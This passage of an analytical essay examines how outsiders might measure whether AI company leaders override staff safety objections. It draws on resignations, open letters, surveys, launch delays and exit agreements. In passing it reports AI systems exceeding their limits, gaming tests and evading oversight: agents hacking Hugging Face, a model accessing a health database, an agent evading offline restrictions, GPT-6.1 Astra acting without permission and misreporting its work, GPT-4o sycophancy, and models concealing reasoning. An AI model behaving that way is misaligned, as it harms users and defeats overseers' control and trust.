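Messages like these aren't yet objections, and the same report suggests that some concerns took a while to reach leaders. Nine people said that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. In September, after Coxon's posts, six people said that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development. Others may well have gone to their leaders earlier. The reporters spoke to a dozen employees, enough to show that such conversations took place but not how many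 led to an objection.

Concerns that people share only with colleagues affect the override rate in the same way as concerns they never voice. If people keep complaints among colleagues mainly when they think they can't change a decision, the objections that reach leaders are the ones more likely to succeed, and the rate falls.

An outsider who reads a leaked chat could make the opposite error and count every complaint as an override. With three known overrides and one known accommodation, the override share is 75 percent. Counting six complaints that no leader had heard as overrides too would raise it to 90 percent.

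Sometimes leaders already share the concern. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, a junior researcher could reasonably conclude that leaders know about the danger and have decided to go ahead anyway, and she might see no point in objecting. The project would then continue with no objection on record, even though most of the staff were worried about it.

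Employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with upper management, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), who cite earlier research on audits. Their paper, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examines how an independent party could check whether an AI company follows its own safety rules. They also list self-censorship among the obstacles, so a reviewer's interviews would recover only some of the unraised concerns. An analyst would have to keep these concerns separate from objections that leaders had already heard, since leaders had not yet had a chance to respond to them.

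### Three explained departures

Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He later described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped, and said events such as the Hugging Face hack had added to his worry. Nolan's account of the resignation includes no request from Coxon that a leader refused.

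David Robinson left OpenAI the following month after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticized "iterative deployment," OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation.

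Robinson also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in how the company thought, but that its pace made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He may have objected to many particular decisions over the years, but he may never have fully pressed his largest concern, about the company's whole approach, because he expected to fail.

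Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might put the company behind its competitors. Of the three accounts, this one comes closest to describing how leaders respond to objections, but it is an impression of many decisions, so an analyst could not record it as a single override. Zarkesh also praises Anthropic for costly choices, including a delay to its next large training run.

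Public explanations for departures like these show that informed people lost confidence in their employers, but they add little to a count of overrides unless they also describe a disputed decision and its outcome.

### Departures with little or no explanation

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson calling his own resignation "something of a cliché." Protest resignations may seem so familiar partly because people who leave without a statement give reporters nothing to quote.

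Many departures fall between a published essay and complete silence. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, published a letter in February 2026 saying that employees constantly face pressure "to set aside what matters most." In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and contrasts Sharma with Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI quietly. Before leaving, Cunningham sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's negative effects. Sharma's public letter contained less detail about a dispute than Cunningham's internal message, which outsiders know about only because it reached the press.

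A person's reasons for publishing also affect who appears in the record. Landymore notes that some resignation letters serve to clear the writer's name or promote a new startup. Someone moving to another large company may have more to lose from a public quarrel. Neither circumstance is strong evidence of how the previous employer handled objections.

If people leave silently after losing an argument, the observed override share falls, as it does when a company gags its critics. An analyst can raise the share by counting unexplained departures as protests, but people also leave for money, for family or because they are tired.

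### Why the latest months look quiet

Zarkesh published his letter on 26 November 2026, about three months after he left. He therefore probably left shortly before Coxon, who resigned in early September. A list of explained departures compiled at the end of October would have included Coxon but not Zarkesh.

Delays in explaining departures can create a false trend. Suppose four people leave a company over safety every month and eventually explain why. One speaks immediately, two after three months and one after six. Nothing about the company changes during the year. At the end of November, an analyst sorts the explanations by the month each person left.

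| Month of departure | Left over safety | Had explained by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| May | 4 | 4 |
| June | 4 | 3 |
| July | 4 | 3 |
| August | 4 | 3 |
| September | 4 | 1 |
| October | 4 | 1 |
| November | 4 | 1 |

The apparent three-quarters fall in protest departures since May would disappear if an analyst repeated the count six months later.

Insurers have the same problem with accidents that have not yet led to a claim. They estimate the missing claims from the delays they saw in earlier years. That method needs a long and fairly stable history, which a handful of resignations from AI companies does not provide. Analysts can at least avoid drawing conclusions from the most recent months, or compare periods by counting only explanations published within a fixed time of leaving, such as three months.

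Delay can also change what a witness says. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic after he left, and was surprised by how much his perspective shifted. He says he did not realize how much motivated reasoning he was doing while he worked there. His letter is good evidence of what he believed in November, but weaker evidence of what he thought, or would have told a leader, in the summer.

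Zarkesh also writes that biases become hard to recognize among intelligent colleagues who share them. Some employees may not object because the concern never fully forms while they work there, before they could decide whether to speak up. A critic could reply that Zarkesh's new acquaintances influenced him too, so his change of view might reflect their influence as much as better judgment.

### Who remains to object

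Departures change the next year's objections as well as the public record. Suppose a company has 100 employees, 30 of whom are very worried about safety. Each worried employee raises four objections a year, and leaders override half of them. Each of the other 70 raises one, usually about something smaller, and leaders override a fifth of those. In total, leaders override 74 of 190 objections, or 39 percent.

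Now suppose that 15 of the worried employees leave and the company replaces them with people like the other 70. Staff raise 145 objections the next year and leaders override 47, or 32 percent. The rate has fallen by seven points because leaders hear fewer of the difficult objections, even though they treat each kind as they did before.

A reputation for overriding objections could also keep worried people from joining. They are the applicants most likely to object, so the override rate could then fall partly because of that reputation.

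Leaders may contribute to this sorting unintentionally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* links this to the departure of many safety researchers. One departure can also prompt another. According to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*, safety researcher Rosie Campbell told colleagues in 2024 that she was leaving partly because Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for human-level AI, had left.

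People who leave one company may take their concerns to the next, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and that OpenAI's had not fully understood them. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders may hear more serious objections than OpenAI's do, and could override more of them while being just as receptive.

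Interviewing only the people who stay can overstate or understate how common a problem is. By Goldman's figures, about 16 of 30 safety staff remained at OpenAI. Suppose that 4 of those 16 (25 percent) say that leaders overrode them at least once. The share of the original 30 would be 60 percent (18 people) if leaders had also overridden all 14 who left, and 13 percent (4 people) if they had overridden none of them.

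A calm workforce is therefore hard to interpret. The people who stayed may be the ones leaders listened to, or they may have been less worried from the start. Others stay even though they are very worried. Marks and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, both backed some of Coxon's claims while keeping their jobs. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that week and encouraged those who remained to ask how to use their leverage. Until October, any survey would have counted Robinson among those who stayed.

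### What 1,386 signatures measure

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, looks like a much broader sample of staff opinion than three explained departures. It asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list made at launch on 28 July 2026 (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Seventy signatories left a public comment. The total later reached 1,386, according to a post by Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI afterwards fired.

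Wang guessed that the signatories made up about 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier AI companies, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The percentage depends on which companies and jobs are counted, and thezvi, which reproduces the post, gives no calculation for it. Even if the guess is right, nobody knows whether the other 90 percent disagreed with the letter, hadn't heard of it, or agreed but were afraid to sign.

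A signature also does not show that the signatory disagreed with company leaders. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee could sign because she thought her company was reckless or because she agreed with her chief executive that no company could safely slow down alone.

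Signatories were also addressing Washington. Unless an employee separately asked someone at the company to change a decision, leaders had no objection to override. An analyst who counted 1,386 overrides because development continued would be mistaking support for a policy, some of it from the leaders themselves, for overruled objections.

The anonymous signatures are a little evidence about fear. About 24 percent of the signatories at launch withheld their names, even though senior people at two of the companies had signed. In 2024, 6 of the 13 signatories (46 percent) of an earlier open letter from current and former AI company staff stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The later drop to 24 percent doesn't establish that staff had become less afraid. The 2024 signatories were criticizing their companies' confidentiality agreements, which was probably riskier than joining a statement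 that one's own leaders supported. Thirteen people are also too few for a reliable comparison.

### What anonymous interviews add

Anonymous interviews can reach people who would never sign a letter. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the two dozen or more people Mills interviewed for Axios in November 2026 feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. They also worried that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game the tests, and that advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning.

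These interviews are good evidence that serious disagreement existed inside both companies. They don't measure how common it was, because reporters find sources through contacts and speak to those willing to talk. Even if all two dozen sources were current employees, they would be fewer than 2 in every 1,000 by Wang's estimate of the workforce. A fear that executives will choose profit concerns future decisions, so it can't be counted as an override.

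Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Daily Sabah and Mint both published summaries of the Axios report, so a search might turn up three articles based on one set of interviews. Daily Sabah reports the split among insiders over whether to stop training, while Mint describes a conflict between worried workers and managers focused on the AI race. A reader of Mint alone would be more likely to assume that leaders were overriding their staff.

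### Surveys of AI company staff

Researchers could survey people about whether they had raised their concerns. There seems to be no public survey of staff at the frontier companies that covers both this question and trust in internal channels, and that reports its sampling method and response rate. The study that Mousicos reports concerns "AI workers," a term that could cover people at thousands of firms. Readers can't apply its result to OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing whom the researchers asked and how many replied.

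Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. That figure measures belief and does not show whether the respondents had objected to anything at work. Companies also survey their own staff. Landymore quotes employees' worries about job losses from an internal Anthropic survey that reached the public through The Telegraph.

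Even a confidential survey would probably miss some concerns. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a global consulting firm where employees filled in a short questionnaire and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20 to 41 percent of 44 sessions, depending on how high a rating had to be to count as favorable, someone gave a favorable rating and later voiced a substantive concern. Employees also softened their criticisms and limited how much they disclosed. Consultants are not AI researchers, but the result is a reason not to treat a high satisfaction score as proof that staff have nothing to report.

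A more useful questionnaire would ask whether an employee had a safety concern about a decision in the past year, whether she told anyone with power over the decision, and what happened next. The answers would distinguish concerns that employees kept to themselves from concerns that were overruled, which signatures and resignation letters can't do. A low response rate would still leave a wide range of possible results, as the missing men did in the Minneapolis survey. The questionnaire would also need to go to former employees, preferably soon after they leave and again some months later, since Zarkesh might have answered differently in August than he did in November.

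## Objections that leaders accepted

When leaders accept an objection, outsiders rarely hear about it. If an engineer persuades them to delay a launch by a month for more testing, she has no grievance to take to a reporter. Talking about it would embarrass a leader who listened to her, and the company could fire her if it treated the disclosure as a leak.

Outsiders couldn't spot the change themselves, because the company never announced the March date. They can't tell a plan that leaders dropped from one that never existed. Even someone with access to the company's project schedule might find only the new date, listed among other launches delayed by a late supplier or a key engineer's illness.

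Many accepted objections come too early to look like disputes. A researcher who asks for an extra safeguard at the first design meeting may get it within a minute. If she asks the day before launch, leaders have to disappoint customers or refuse her. The accommodations that outsiders know about are therefore probably skewed toward late, disruptive ones.

Even a publicly reported delay may reveal little about why it happened. In December 2025 the newsletter *AI Roundup 147* mentioned that Google had released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its model built for harder problems, "after delays for safety evaluations." Google had said at the main Gemini 3 launch that it would take extra time to test Deep Think. A reader can't tell whether a worried tester persuaded Google to add that time or Google had always planned it.

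### Why companies publicize some precautions

Companies also have reasons to advertise their caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as getting AI companies to compete on safety. That works only if rivals, customers and job candidates know what precautions the company takes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei on how this helps with recruiting. Amodei asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the effect but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

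A chief executive can announce a delay while employees feel unable to discuss how it came about, which leaves leaders to choose which accommodations become public. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi responds to people who dismiss AI companies' talk of danger as marketing, arguing that companies trying to spread such a message would not discourage their own employees from talking about the same risks. That is a reasonable argument about warnings, but it doesn't rule out selective publicity for precautions.

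Leaders will probably prefer to announce precautions that make them look principled over ones that reveal how close they came to a mistake. They may also present the decision as their own. A chief executive can write that the company has decided to wait without mentioning the employee who spent two months arguing for the delay, and that employee may prefer to stay out of the news.

An outsider may know that leaders delayed a release for safety reasons but not whether anyone had objected to it internally. If 3 overrides and 4 such delays are public, the observed share of objections that were overridden could be anywhere from 43 percent, if all four delays were responses to objections, to 100 percent, if none were.

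### Attributing a decision to an objection

To call a decision an accommodation, an analyst has to establish that someone objected, that leaders then changed their plan, and that they would not have made the change anyway. Outsiders can sometimes establish the first two from dates, but the third depends on what would have happened if nobody had objected.

When leaders cancel a launch after a model fails a test, the failure may explain the decision by itself, or it may be the basis of an objection that they accepted. If leaders learned of the failure only because a researcher insisted that they look at it, the test and the objection both contributed to the decision. If a written rule blocks every model that scores below a threshold, the launch stops whether or not anyone objects, though leaders may have adopted that rule years earlier because they accepted an objection.

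Incidents raise the same difficulty. A security breach may frighten leaders into acting without prompting from employees, or it may strengthen the case of an employee they had been ignoring.

Internal documents could help an analyst judge whether an objection changed what leaders did, especially a launch plan from before the objection and a record of what leaders discussed afterwards. It would also help to know whether the company had released other models with equally bad results when nobody objected. Outsiders have neither kind of evidence for most of the decisions described below.

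### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what work it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off in which the new model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on hard tasks but sometimes continued without permission.

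The developer shelved a model that had performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* could not identify the evaluations, but it calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Such decisions are rare at least among the cases that became public.

Press accounts don't name anyone who objected. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers flagged problematic behavior during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the delay to concerns "voiced by its researchers." The OpenAI researchers may have urged leaders to cancel the launch, or handed over the test results and left the decision to others. It is also unclear whether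 anyone there argued for releasing the model.

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. If OpenAI treats safety tests that way, nobody needed to win an argument to stop the rollout. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, also quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the decision but said, "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made."

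Recent incidents had also put OpenAI under pressure. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and one of its models had accessed an Australian health database. On 25 September the company reported that another agent had got around restrictions meant to keep it offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this agent was not running on GPT-6.1 Astra. So the incident did not reveal a fault in the shelved model, though it could have made leaders more nervous about any model that exceeded its instructions.

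The commercial cost may have been modest, because OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, only that month and customers already had a new model to use. By late November the company had released a successor, which thezvi's *AI #196* calls Astra 6.2. If OpenAI fixed the faults first, the decision delayed a capable model by about two months. If some of the faults remained, OpenAI only partly accommodated any objection behind the decision.

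The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI changed this decision on safety grounds. Calling the change an accommodation also assumes that the researchers' warnings, and not just their test scores, made a difference.

### Anthropic delays training and launches

Two months later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described the steps the company was taking on its own. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay could grow if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

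Anthropic also postponed the launch of some finished models because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Scripps News reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. It also reported that Anthropic had continued to release models and updates in recent months.

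Moving the training date was a substantive change. Anthropic was also reassigning over 100 technical employees, including some senior leaders, to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur relays Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial when only a few months often separate the leading US companies.

The published accounts name no employee who asked leaders to postpone this training run. The statements by Jacob Coxon and the two colleagues who backed him show that people at Anthropic were worried, but don't connect any particular request to the delay. Amodei wrote in September that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He may have reached that view alone, or staff may have persuaded him over months of private conversation.

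Amodei said the decision was proactive and that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Nolan reports rumors from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts thought they were overblown. The rumors are too weak to outweigh Amodei's statement, though outsiders can't check that statement either.

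Outside pressure is easier to document. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A training run due to begin in November may already have been delayed by the time of the protest. Shaya Zarkesh's letter of 26 November praises Anthropic for delaying its next large run. If he meant the same run, at least one former employee knew of the delay before Amodei published his essay.

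Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. That doesn't prove that leaders chose the delay to please investors, since they couldn't have been sure how the market would react, and Amodei called the delays costly. But some of the work also had commercial value. Anthropic was setting up highly restricted computing clusters to make its models and technical secrets harder to steal, and a company might postpone training to protect those assets even if nobody had raised a safety concern.

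The outcome could still change. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. If an employee did object to a November start, Anthropic has so far responded with a delay of at least six weeks, and it isn't yet clear how much of the objection it will meet.

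### LaMDA and the people who wanted a release

People also leave because they think a company is too cautious. Around 2020, Google researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer wanted to let the public use a chatbot they were working on, which later became LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives turned them down, saying the system did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

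De Freitas and Shazeer were objecting to caution, so their complaint isn't an objection in the sense used here. Their departure is evidence that leaders had given safety considerable weight, even when that meant losing two valuable researchers. An analyst who treated every researcher's departure as a sign that leaders had overridden a safety concern would draw the opposite conclusion.

It is hard to say whose concerns Google's executives were addressing when they withheld the LaMDA chatbot. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's team on AI ethics, helped write a 2020 paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind LaMDA. Google pushed Gebru out that December in a dispute over the paper and fired Mitchell two months later. Leaders can evidently make a cautious decision and still treat people who argue for caution badly. The two researchers' warnings are consistent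 with the decision to withhold the chatbot, but nothing public establishes that they caused it.

Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that invented facts could have damaged the reputation of the search engine that earned most of Google's money, and chat answers offered less obvious space for ads. A smaller company with the same safety standards might have released the product.

The caution didn't last after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By March 2023, Google had opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public. The New York Times reported the following month that two Google employees whose job was to review AI products had tried to stop a chatbot launch because they believed the chatbot produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google presented Bard as an experiment and limited access at first, so it at best partly accommodated the reviewers' objection.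 Given the danger they described, the launch looks close to an override.

An analyst who studied Google in 2021 would have recorded a company that put safety before a launch, but by 2023 would have found much the opposite. The record of a delay should include the date it ended. Otherwise, a plan that leaders held back for two years and then carried out over new objections would still be listed as a success for caution.

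### A company describes its own override

Companies occasionally disclose that they went ahead despite a warning. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and validated their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the decision in a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

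Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the model had done well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against these results, released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

This case fits the definition of an override fairly well, although the testers' concern was vague. OpenAI said that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. An analyst who counted only clear warnings of danger would leave the case out. Nobody outside the company knows the testers' names or how strongly they raised their concern.

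OpenAI published its account after millions of people had been able to use the model and many had complained. Had the update worked well, the company would have had no reason to mention that a few testers felt uneasy. Suppose OpenAI released 20 updates despite such unease and one went badly wrong. Outsiders would hear only about that one and might conclude that the testers were always right. Counting the other 19 decisions would change both the override rate and any judgment of how wise the overrides were.

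OpenAI also promised in 2025 to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other measurements looked good. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's conduct, although the model had improved in some respects. The 2025 promise may have contributed to that decision. If so, the testers whom leaders overrode in April 2025 had some influence on a decision 17 months later, and that influence would not appear in a record that sorted each objection by its immediate result.

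### When internal reviewers disagree in print

Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its own models, meaning that they might act against people's intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Its authors judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. Alongside it, Anthropic released a separate review by METR and comments from an internal team whose job is to challenge the company's safety arguments.

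The internal reviewers endorsed the overall risk assessment but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. They wrote like colleagues suggesting improvements for next time. Outsiders could read the disagreement without anyone having to resign, which makes it a useful contrast with the disputes that reach the press. It is evidence that at least one team at Anthropic could criticize a safety document and see its criticism published.

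Outsiders can't learn much about how leaders respond to objections from the published review of Anthropic's report, which was mainly about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had released the model in May 2025, before the review, so leaders had no pending launch to delay. The reviewers also agreed with the report's main conclusion, and readers don't know whether Anthropic would have published a review that rejected it.

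Companies could make such reviews more informative by promising, before anyone knows the verdict, to publish them. Ideally, they would publish each review with a short account of what leaders changed in response. Reviewers might still soften their comments if they expected the public to read them, but the verdict would no longer affect whether the review appeared.

### Does pressure on AI companies usually work?

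Rob Wiblin's claim that pressure on AI companies has a remarkable record concerns cases in which companies accommodated that pressure. He examines in detail a draft federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the federal government could stop a company from training a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports.

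The text leaked in October 2026 and drew heavy criticism. In *AI #191*, thezvi thought that Anthropic's first explanations made matters worse and that Amodei's later response was better. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that limited state laws. When Wiblin discussed the case in early November, the proposed changes would have let states set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches, but not halt training or deployment. Diario TI reports that by 30 November Amodei was arguing that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to demand more.

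Anthropic's position clearly changed, plausibly because of the leak and the criticism, though the November congressional elections may also have changed what kind of law Anthropic thought could pass. The case is weaker evidence about the effect of staff objections. Wiblin complained that the private lobbying had made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object, and he urged Anthropic employees to speak up afterwards. Some may have done so, but nobody has publicly identified an employee whose objection changed the text.

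Staff deserve more of the credit in an older case. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google then did what they asked and said it would not renew the contract, although bad publicity outside the company also contributed to the decision.

The press sometimes reports failed pressure too. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported in 2026 that Google had signed a new deal with the Pentagon, "blindsiding and enraging some employees." The deal was news because the customer was the military and the employees were angry. But employees surprised by the deal had no chance to object before Google signed it, so the deal would not appear in a list of failed campaigns or a count of overrides.

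Private failures are much less visible. A researcher who asks her manager three times to reconsider a launch and then gives up leaves nothing for an advocate to cite. Suppose that staff try to change 60 decisions and succeed in 12. If half of the successes become known, but only 4 of the 48 failures do, outsiders will see 6 successes and 4 failures. They will conclude that pressure works 60 percent of the time, when the true rate is 20 percent.

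People who want to encourage pressure mostly describe arguments that someone won, so their accounts overstate how often objections succeed. Resignation statements have the opposite bias.

A fairer test would list campaigns when they begin. A researcher could record every open letter in which AI company staff make a specific demand, then check a year later what the company had done. Failures would then be as likely to enter the list as successes. The test would still cover only public campaigns, which employees may start after private requests have failed.

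Wiblin also made a claim about effort, which can hold even if most attempts fail. If each attempt takes an afternoon and one in twenty prevents a dangerous launch, the other nineteen afternoons are worth spending. But some employees' careers suffer when they object, and the estimate of effort, like the success rate, leaves out people whose attempts failed without becoming public.

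## What nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements removed from the record

Some employees who lose an argument about safety have signed contracts that stop them from talking about it. Nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms keep different things out of the public record.

A *nondisclosure agreement* forbids a person to reveal confidential information. An engineer who has signed one can't tell a reporter that leaders ignored her test results, or that they postponed a launch because of them. A *non-disparagement clause* forbids criticism, including criticism that reveals nothing confidential. Under such a clause, she couldn't call the company careless even if she based that opinion entirely on its published reports, but she could praise it.

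Nondisclosure agreements hide both overrides and accommodations, while non-disparagement clauses mainly hide overrides. But describing an override usually means revealing what happened inside the company, which a nondisclosure agreement already forbids. A former OpenAI employee with ties to METR made this point in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote, arguing that a ban on disparagement matters only for criticism based on public information. If that is right, a company that drops the ban lets former staff give their opinions, but not the details an analyst needs to record a disputed decision and its outcome.

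### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his first public statement was "I resigned." Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, resigned the same week, and reporters wondered why former staff said so little. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, pointed to one explanation, the agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, which she had seen.

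The agreement forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity (the ownership stake they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars.

Five days later, in a follow-up for Vox, Piper described how OpenAI had used these terms. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release or lose their stake, but in two cases the documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, a company representative insisted on the seven-day limit.

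OpenAI was a private company, so staff couldn't sell their stakes on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell. One former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his stake and told him instead that he would not be eligible for future tender offers, which would have left him with a valuable stake he couldn't sell.

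Sam Altman apologized on 18 May, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper found his signature on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or block its sale. Whether or not he had read them closely, the threat of losing equity could have kept former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

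The ban on acknowledging the agreement also misled outsiders about why former staff were silent. Analysts can allow for the silence if they know that former staff can't speak, but otherwise they will probably assume that former staff had little to complain about. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements since 2017 or earlier, so outsiders could have made this mistake for about seven years.

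### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years there, working mostly on forecasting. To keep his stake, he had to sign an exit agreement that barred him from ever criticizing the company. He expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth if he refused, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. News outlets put the sum at $1.7 million to $2 million.

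He refused, explaining that he wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI later, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He gave up the money only for the right to express opinions. The duty of confidentiality he had been under since he joined still kept him from describing what he had seen.

Few people would accept those terms. Someone with one mild complaint would lose as much as someone with ten grave ones, so accepting made sense mainly for people who expected to have something serious to say. The agreement therefore reduced the number of critics, and those who remained were probably more alarmed than the typical departing employee. It also put the most pressure on people with large stakes. Many of them would have been early or senior employees, who were the most likely to know how leaders made decisions.

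OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's first article. It soon promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, so refusing to sign may have cost him much less than he expected. Other departing employees had to decide before OpenAI made that promise, and by Piper's account most of those pressured to sign did so.

### The release and its exception

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel their vested equity. The memo, which CNBC saw, also said that OpenAI would not enforce any non-disparagement terms they had signed. In a public statement, the company promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit documents and to release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual."

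A mutual non-disparagement clause also stops the company from criticizing the person who left. If OpenAI waived only the employee's half, it would have to stay silent about someone who was free to criticize it, which may explain why its release of former employees made an exception for mutual clauses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees, and there is no public list of the rest. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* named an Anthropic co-founder among the people who might still be subject to the terms. If the exception covers people who left OpenAI in 2020 to start Anthropic, it restricts what they can say about one of the best-known departures in the industry.

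The release emails also differed. One former employee reported being released from the non-disparagement clause, while another quoted an email in which OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement." The second person had less protection because OpenAI could change its intentions.

William Saunders, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in February 2024 and signed the agreement. OpenAI later emailed him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he still told TIME in June that he might never be able to access equity worth millions because he was giving the interview. Analysts who count everyone who got such an email as free to speak will overestimate how many people felt free to do so.

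### Anthropic's agreements

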